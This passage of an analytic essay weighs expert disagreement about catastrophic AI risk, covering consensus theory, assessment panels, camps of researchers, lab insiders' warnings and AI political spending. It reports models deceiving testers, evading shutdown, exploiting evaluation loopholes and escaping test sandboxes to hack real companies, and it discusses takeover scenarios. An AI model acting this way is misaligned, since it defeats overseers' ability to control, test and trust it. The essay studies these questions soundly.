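Miller sets out three conditions that make such explanations unlikely, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

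- **Shared standards:** everyone means the same thing by the claim and accepts the same kinds of evidence for it.
- **Converging evidence:** different kinds of evidence seem to support the same answer, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in their backgrounds, employers and interests.

Miller argues that a consensus needs diversity even when the evidence is good. Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analysis of the smoke. Then it emerges that tobacco companies helped pay for all of the studies. The evidence still appears to converge, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

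The consensus on human-caused warming does well on all three of Miller's conditions. Chemists, oceanographers and people who drill ice cores reach the same conclusion by separate methods, and they work in both oil-exporting and oil-importing countries. There is no consensus on catastrophic AI risk to test, but the conditions can still show how much weight one would deserve if it formed now.

The debate over AI risk has weak shared standards, even for its basic terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found people on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Their examples include Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises the focus on existential risk, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of it. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should mainly mean extinction,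 a narrower meaning than in the AI Impacts survey, which included permanent disempowerment.

The standards of evidence are also unsettled. If a model lies in a scenario that researchers have staged, one expert may see an early warning, while another sees a program continuing the story it was given. People who study AI risk have no shared equations. Physicists do, and Miller thinks this is enough for real agreement about what the equations predict, even though physicists disagree just as deeply about what quantum mechanics means.

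Researchers can test claims about existing models in several ways, and for some of these claims the evidence converges. The case that AI poses an extinction risk rests mostly on reasoning and analogy. Several arguments for the same conclusion are weaker evidence than several independent measurements, particularly if the arguments share a premise, such as that future systems will pursue goals of their own.

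The evidence lacks diversity because so much of it comes from a few companies. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. The companies also largely design the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. This resembles Miller's tobacco example, except that the direction of the bias is harder to guess. A company normally has reason to hide that its product lies, so an admission is more believable than a denial. However, some critics suspect that alarming results also serve as advertising.

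Miller adds that a claim can be true and well supported without a trustworthy consensus behind it. In that case, expert agreement adds no support, and people have to examine the reasons for the claim.

### How the assessment bodies handle disagreement

Governments usually ask panels to read the papers rather than count them, and the IPCC is the model most people have in mind. It does no research of its own. Scientists assess the published work, and experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, with the scientists in the room to defend its accuracy. An oil-exporting state can hold up a sentence it dislikes, so a strong sentence that survives carries some weight. The scientists also grade their confidence, using "very likely", for instance, to mean a probability of at least 90 percent.

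The IPCC took three decades to reach its present conclusion about the cause of warming. In 1990 it was certain that human emissions would add to the greenhouse effect, but it expected unequivocal detection in the temperature record to take at least another decade. In 1995 it saw "a discernible human influence" on the climate. Its confidence that greenhouse gases or human activity had caused most of the recent warming rose from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

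This sequence slightly complicates the story of the Marshall Institute. When the institute published its report on the sun in 1989, the basic physics of greenhouse gases was settled, but whether human-caused warming had appeared in the temperature record was not. A scientist could respectably doubt that it had, though hardly any could by 2013.

AI has two international bodies that people compare with the IPCC, and both use looser procedures. World leaders asked for the first at a summit in Britain in 2023. Its latest report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to accept. A country named in the report therefore nominated a panel member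 but did not necessarily agree to any particular sentence.

The varied group of reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and one of the senior advisers, Thomas Dietterich, had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions slanted. Where the experts cannot agree, Bengio and colleagues tend to describe a range. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its recent pace or "accelerate dramatically". They write that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe".

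The UN General Assembly set up the second body in 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It must record both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but only on civilian uses of AI. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous", and none of them has to endorse every point. The United Nations (2026) says a comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

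The panel writes that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. It attaches no grades of confidence to these statements and describes no dispute among experts about them. It does list other areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and productivity and the extent to which AI could help someone create a pandemic.

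The two bodies overlap too much to confirm each other's findings independently. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and at least two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, including for its description of the risk that AI systems will depart from human goals. Such overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the findings wrong, but a warning that appears in both documents has less support than it would if two independent groups had issued it.

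### Four claims, from observation to forecast

The argument that loss of control could end in extinction contains at least four claims:

1. Existing models have deceived their testers and escaped limits that people set for them.
2. More capable models will do the same.
3. People could lose control of those models.
4. Human extinction would follow.

Scientists can check the claim about existing models with the usual scientific methods. The United Nations panel defines deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's knowledge, plans or capabilities, and reports that it is "increasingly observed in practice". In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed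 that AI agents had escaped test environments. Another team can repeat a laboratory test with different wording to see whether the model still misbehaves, and investigators can read the logs of an escape.

These results establish less than the word "deception" may suggest, because the panel's definition does not require a model to have intentions or feelings. Someone can accept every experiment and still doubt that models want anything. The experiments also do not show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, since researchers provoked it in a laboratory. Models' ability to recognise tests makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because the scenario looks artificial. Even so, the claim that such behaviour occurs is about as well established as anything in this young field.

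Researchers can partly test whether more capable models will do the same, because each new model provides another case. Few people doubt that more capable models are coming. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. But greater ability does not determine how a system will behave. Developers might train their models not to deceive, or to deceive without getting caught, and the two results could look identical from outside. The panel warns that testers have no reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its capabilities or intentions. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings might eventually provide one.

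The claim that people could lose control of AI is harder to test, and it is often unclear because "losing control" can mean two things. The panel says that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows as people give the agents more freedom to act. That would include an agent that escapes and is switched off the next day. The broader meaning is that people can no longer correct or stop AI at all. The lack of a reliable method of control is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that people will lose control.

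Extinction is the AI risk furthest from anything researchers can observe. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argues that it is extremely unlikely. In their account, one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and AI is not in a position to do any of these to people. It depends on humans to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep it going, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to preserve humanity. Replacing those workers would take a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to intervene while it was being built.

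The usual answer is that a capable system would understand this too, and would cooperate until it no longer needed anybody. Swoboda and colleagues add another possibility to the familiar reasons why a system might resist correction: a system able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than humans, and could then anticipate their attempts to stop it. If that is right, people may miss their chances to intervene because they don't recognise them. Both arguments are about machines and an economy that do not exist.

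A forecast can be settled when it follows from a theory that scientists have tested in other ways. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and in 1990 the IPCC could be certain of further warming because laboratory physics had shown how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts, from how an AI model is trained, what it will do once it is much more capable than its trainers.

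Two people can therefore agree completely about current models and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Suppose both are certain that models have deceived their testers. One thinks it 70 percent likely that more capable models will do the same, 40 percent likely that people would then lose control, and 20 percent likely that extinction would follow. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction. The other person's estimates are 90, 80 and 70 percent, which give about 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but no experiment so far could show that either person is wrong.

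The evidence on misuse, a separate route to catastrophe, is just as uneven. It is strongest for computer security, where a flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. The UN panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets of data. On a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known weaknesses in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This falls well short of demonstrating that the models would help, though nobody would want to run the experiment that would settle the question.

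The charge of denial fits only some statements about AI risk. A public figure who told voters today that no AI model had ever deceived its testers would be contradicting documented results, and would begin to resemble the Marshall Institute. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely contradicts no such result. A campaigner who announced that science had proved AI will kill everyone would also be misrepresenting the evidence, because nobody has made that finding.

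### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Some people who expect catastrophe accept that experts disagree and argue that this should frighten everyone more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the case in an online supplement to the book, *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligent AI, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that global nuclear war posed a substantial risk of catastrophe.

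A scientific field's immaturity usually keeps people safe, because dangerous machines are hard to build without understanding how they work. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near making a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is different because companies "grow" their models through training and can make them more powerful without knowing how they work. They ask readers to imagine physicists growing ever bigger nuclear bombs this way while arguing about the side effects, a disagreement that would reassure nobody.

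The strongest part of the argument is that AI systems are grown rather than designed. Companies do build systems whose inner workings they do not understand, so a lack of understanding does not prevent them from building a dangerous one. Politicians are therefore mistaken if they treat disagreement among experts as a reason to relax.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker. Its scientists would have been judging what a war with nuclear weapons would do, whereas AI researchers are judging what an unbuilt system would do on its own. A closer parallel is the physicist Edward Teller's concern in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had a good enough theory to calculate that it would not, but AI researchers cannot yet settle their own concern by calculation. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the field, but it doesn't show whether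 such a calculation would confirm the danger or rule it out.

Comparing AI to the imaginary bombs also assumes part of what is in dispute, since everybody already knows that bombs are dangerous. Someone less worried might compare AI to steam engines, which people built long before they had a science of heat. Boilers burst and killed people, and engineers learned from the accidents. Which comparison fits AI better depends largely on whether people would survive the first serious failure and be able to correct it, and experts disagree about that.

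The field's immaturity also counts against confident warnings. If nobody understands AI systems well enough to show that they are safe, probably nobody understands them well enough to know that they will kill everyone. Richards and colleagues write that "the unknowns grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, and argue that this makes it impractical to plan around them. Their objection also applies to their own forecast of "extremely unlikely", which is a confident claim about the distant future and needs as much support as the opposite claim.

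Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate this. They say that widespread disagreement does not establish their book's thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments. A defender of their confidence could add that people can sometimes predict an outcome without understanding the details, as when someone who can't predict a single move in a chess game still predicts that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. But that prediction is based on many past games between strong and weak players, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a machine that is far better at everything.

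If the field is too immature to justify confidence in either direction, a wide range of probabilities remains, and people disagree about how to act on it. Richards and colleagues liken the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even the smallest chance decisive. That is a good reply to someone who wants to reorganise society around a one-in-a-billion danger, but a poor one to the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent. Risks that large would justify serious precautions without assuming an infinite penalty, although the medians are themselves rough guesses from the same immature field.

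## Which scientists stand on which side, and why they disagree

The founders of the Marshall Institute were eminent scientists who disputed findings outside their own fields. By contrast, most of the prominent scientists who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe work in AI, as do many of those who warn of one.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's AI depends on. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune interview with him, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

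Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In late 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years. He argues that many copies of one AI model can each study different material and then pool what they have learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. He expects this advantage to make machines more intelligent than people, and he knows of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

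Michael I. Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley and another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that no step in Hinton's argument is credible. That is too sweeping, because one of those steps is that many copies of a model can run at once and combine what they learn, and companies already train large models this way. Jordan also says Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain operates, but in 2023 Hinton said he had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains do. The weakest step in Hinton's argument is from faster learning to a machine that people cannot control, and neither man has evidence that settles it.

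Bengio has worried mainly about AI systems that try to preserve themselves and deceive people. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on an AI meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. He still stands by his warning, since a possible fix helps only if companies adopt it, and the UN panel he co-chairs still calls the control of AI agents an unsolved problem. Fortune also reported that LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders known for supporting work on existential risk, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute.

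LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, though the headline of her article applies that phrase to extinction too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because the labs had built leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them.

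Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, described the same events differently. He wrote that models had hacked their way into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Both descriptions can be accurate, because the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the agents had been told to hack something, but not a real company. LeCun sees a failure of containment that better engineers would have avoided. Marks is concerned that the models went further than anyone wanted, which a stronger sandbox would not change.

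LeCun gave broader reasons in Seoul on 12 October, as Park (2026) reported in the South Korean outlet iNews24. He said that today's AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, and that it is not smart enough to control humanity. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, and so thinks no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He also thinks developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

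LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is important because AI researchers spend much of their time writing software, and the scenario that most worries his opponents begins with AI that speeds up AI research. If he is wrong about how far those two skills can take a machine, he could also be wrong to expect gradual progress, even if the rest of his argument is right.

LeCun also has a company to promote. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, which builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). These systems learn how their surroundings behave from video and spatial data, not just text. LeCun has said they may take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025). Investors who expect language models to overtake people at everything within a few years have little reason to fund a rival approach, so he benefits if they doubt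 that forecast.

LeCun held these opinions before the company existed, however. In June 2023 he called the fear of extinction "preposterous" and predicted that language models would be a passing fad (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). Meta had a stake in the first opinion, but the second did not serve its interests, because it was building language models itself. The Marshall founders also held their beliefs before they had a sponsor, but unlike them, LeCun is arguing about a technology he helped to invent.

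### Eminent outsiders

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on the equations that describe black holes, comes closer to the Marshall founders. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) disputes the forecast that AI will improve itself, faster and faster, until it far exceeds human intelligence. He grants that some systems already improve parts of their own learning machinery, but he compares the full forecast to the attempt to create life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what score a machine could have been trained to maximise that would have led it to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

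The comparison with chemistry is a fair warning that working parts may not add up to a working whole. It applies less well to AI that works alongside human researchers, because progress could become dangerously fast long before AI could do research alone. A familiar answer to the question about scores is that natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not calculus, yet still produced people who discovered calculus. Klainerman might reject that answer, since he thinks the mind explores a reality that extends beyond the physical world.

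Like Seitz, he is therefore an eminent scientist disputing experts in a field outside his own. But he proposes a consortium to give academics powerful AI tools under enforceable guarantees that protect their unpublished ideas, which would not obviously benefit AI companies. He matches one of the six features of the Marshall pattern.

The worried side has outsiders as well. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Max Tegmark made his name in cosmology before he turned to AI. Excluding outsiders would remove people from both sides, and the three Turing laureates would still disagree.

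### More than two camps

McQue (2026) points out in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the argument over AI has a range of factions. At least four matter here, and each would call someone different the contrarian.

The first camp expects people to lose control of AI, or thinks this likely enough to justify drastic precautions. It includes Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its members tend to treat LeCun as the contrarian, and he is outnumbered among the three laureates. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. That view is much further than LeCun's from the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

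Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, represent a second camp. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They argue that an invention has little effect until organisations rebuild their work around it, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control during that time, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build powerful models. In their view, the contrarians are those who predict that AI will break with the history of every earlier technology.

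Recent advances in what AI can do don't refute this argument, because it concerns how fast people adopt the technology. The argument applies less well to accidents inside the labs, since an agent that escapes from a test can act before any hospital or bank adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm therefore depends partly on whether a system with no official role in the economy could still do enormous damage.

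A third camp puts present harms first. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the power of a few large companies. They say both lab executives and extinction campaigners exaggerate what AI can do. They see the warning itself as the distraction, which reverses Tegmark's comparison with the tobacco industry.

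Bender and Gebru also helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. That view is harder to reconcile with machines that solve research problems in mathematics, although even a system that understands nothing could do damage if it reliably found flaws in other people's software. Critics in this camp want more regulation of AI companies, so they are a poor match for the Marshall scientists, who were useful to industry because they helped delay regulation.

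The fourth camp wants AI to develop faster, or at least opposes slowing it down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, said in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. He suspected that AI leaders who warned of one had "ulterior" reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). LeCun also opposes a slowdown.

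Many AI researchers favor speed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, slightly more of them said they would be optimistic about a faster pace than about a slower one. Huang's certainty is much less common, since most respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least some probability. He also resembles the sponsor in the Marshall pattern more than the scientist. He is chief executive of a chip company that gains from rapid building, and he makes the argument himself rather than through a scientist.

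### Warnings from inside the labs

Unlike the tobacco executives, many senior people at AI companies say in public that their own product could be dangerous.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. (Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, probably because people went on signing.) The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a "real risk" that AI's abilities would then outrun people's capacity to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together, they ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

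The signatories want the ability to slow down but do not ask anyone to use it yet, a narrower request than some descriptions suggest. The statement gives no probability of disaster and does not mention extinction. People could sign it for quite different reasons, and their personal comments suggest that they did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion." Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI's possible impact to that of electricity and wanted people to be "intentional about how it is introduced", a view that Narayanan and Kapoor might accept.

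Still, the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their signatures can't show what share of lab employees agree, because nobody counts the people who read a statement and decline to sign. But they do show that concern about losing control is respectable at the highest level of the industry.

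Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, when he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

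*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under. He did not accuse the companies of faking that work. The researchers could see the danger, but they carried on because they believed a less careful competitor would overtake them if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

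Several colleagues agreed with him in public:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to find one.
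- Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."
- Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to a pseudonymous technology blogger, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Support also came from outside the company. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

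Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy, telling CNN that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him." Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress but said that this did not mean halting training. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees, then seeking agreement among companies in democratic countries and eventually a global deal that included China. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the plan within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown as a gift to China.

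According to paddo, no senior colleague publicly told Coxon he was wrong about the danger. But colleagues' silence is weak evidence that they agreed with him, because employees who thought him absurd had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of 100 million people. The open dissent came from outside the labs and included an online campaign that questioned his motives.

Jordan was the most direct. He told Cerf that young people at these companies often come from the humanities, do no engineering, and meet to discuss "grand science-fiction ideas" much as people once did in Parisian cafés. He said that when they resign, they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. Most of this fits Coxon poorly. He did pretraining research, which is close to the centre of how companies build their models, and according to paddo he left Anthropic before his first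 shares vested, although he may have kept some from OpenAI. Youth also doesn't explain the views of the chief scientists who signed the July statement.

Jordan's point that an insider's alarm can prove little is stronger. Coxon did not work on safety and was at Anthropic only briefly, between six weeks and four months in the accounts that paddo cites. Hubinger does work on safety, but his 10 percent is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. Lab employees know more than outsiders about what unreleased models have done, but their risk estimates depend on what much more capable models will do, and they have no similar access to that.

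Coxon made one accusation that resembles the tobacco story. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, they were publicly understating a danger they believed in. But the gap between their public and private statements is much smaller than it was for tobacco companies, which denied that smoking caused lung cancer. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

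### Why the arguments do not converge

Sceptics may disagree because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. In a survey of 111 AI experts, respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Even so, 78 percent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

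The survey concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. That would help if learning the concepts makes people worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity may also depend on whom a person spends time with, because AI safety researchers coined much of the vocabulary. Knowing a field's terms isn't evidence that its claims are true, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

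Some prominent sceptics know the arguments. In 2019, LeCun debated instrumental convergence at length in public with Bengio and Stuart Russell, and neither side persuaded the other.

In 2023, before it set up its standing panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute examined the question more directly by asking 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. The worried half were specialists in the risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After they had read one another's arguments and discussed them at length, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

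The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to the best question to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or human wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent.

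Ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of that gap, at least among these 22 people. They seem to have differed more in their assumptions about the pace of change and in how much evidence they wanted before accepting a forecast of something unprecedented. The escapes of 2026 are a small real-life version of the experiment. Marks saw them as support for his fears, while LeCun saw bad sandboxes, so each could fit the same events into what he already believed.

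Researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier labs were more inclined than academics to expect this automation to lead to an explosive acceleration, in which each AI designs a better successor.

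The figure of 20 out of 25 may not be representative of researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined or did not answer. They chose many of the participants for having published on the automation of research or attended related workshops. Another ten came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts made in a programme that trains AI safety researchers. People who agree to spend an hour discussing self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

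The divide between labs and universities is more interesting, because both groups had agreed to the same interview. Lab researchers may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models and use them every day. They may also have joined a lab because they already expected fast progress, or come to expect it because their careers and shares depend on it. Academics have less to gain from the forecast, but they also see less of the labs' work, and some have built careers on approaches that the labs' success has pushed aside. The study included only eleven current or former lab researchers and nine academics, too few to tell how much each explanation contributes.

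### Who counts as an expert

Jordan judges expertise by whether someone has built real services for real people. He faults Hinton for never having done so, and he treats Bengio somewhat differently because Bengio acts directly on safety. This test has some value, because engineers who have run large systems know how often things fail and how people recover. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products have millions of users and whose warnings Jordan calls theatre, would also pass it.

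Each step of the argument for catastrophe calls for a different kind of knowledge, and hardly anyone is an expert on all of them. Machine-learning researchers are the best judges of what today's models do. Security engineers know more about whether a sandbox will hold, and the two sides partly agree on this point. LeCun thinks many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher named the same weakness that week as a main reason AI might do great harm. Economists and historians can say how quickly societies adopt inventions. Biologists and emergency planners can help judge whether a disaster could kill everyone.

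Seitz wrote about secondhand smoke, which epidemiologists had studied and he had not. No group of specialists has comparable authority on what happens after machines become more capable than people. Specialists in AI risk come closest, but they have not been able to test their main claims. So a mathematician who doubts their forecasts, or a cosmologist who believes them, is intruding less on other people's expertise than Seitz was.

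Access to evidence may become a larger problem. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If that happens, nearly all the people who know most about the strongest systems will work for organisations with a stake in them, and academics will have to judge those systems from what the owners disclose.

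Past predictions are another way to judge whom to believe, though people on every side have made bad ones. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. What LeCun called a passing fad has lasted well beyond 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong about the speed of progress, which is a modest reason to listen to them about the danger too, although predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting what it will do.

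## Political money on both sides

A sponsor that gains from delay is the easiest of the Marshall pattern's six features to check in the AI dispute, because US law requires most election committees to name their donors. In the campaign for the November 2026 US elections, people who make their living from AI funded both sides of the argument, and they spent more on one congressional seat in Manhattan than on any other.

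Most of the money passed through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

### Money against stricter rules

The biggest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

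Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, for a total of $75 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) and several other accounts give a total of $125 million, but that figure probably includes pledges. The main committee had paid out about $52 million shortly before the election, by Koltai's count, and the network finished with just over $20 million, which is consistent with donations of about $75 million. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

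The main committee passes most of its money to two other committees: Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. According to the news site NOTUS, it also gave $5 million to Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Build American AI claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to sign them up, about a dollar each.

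How the money was spent is harder to trace than where it came from. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that Think Big and American Mission paid suppliers through shell companies to hide what they were buying.

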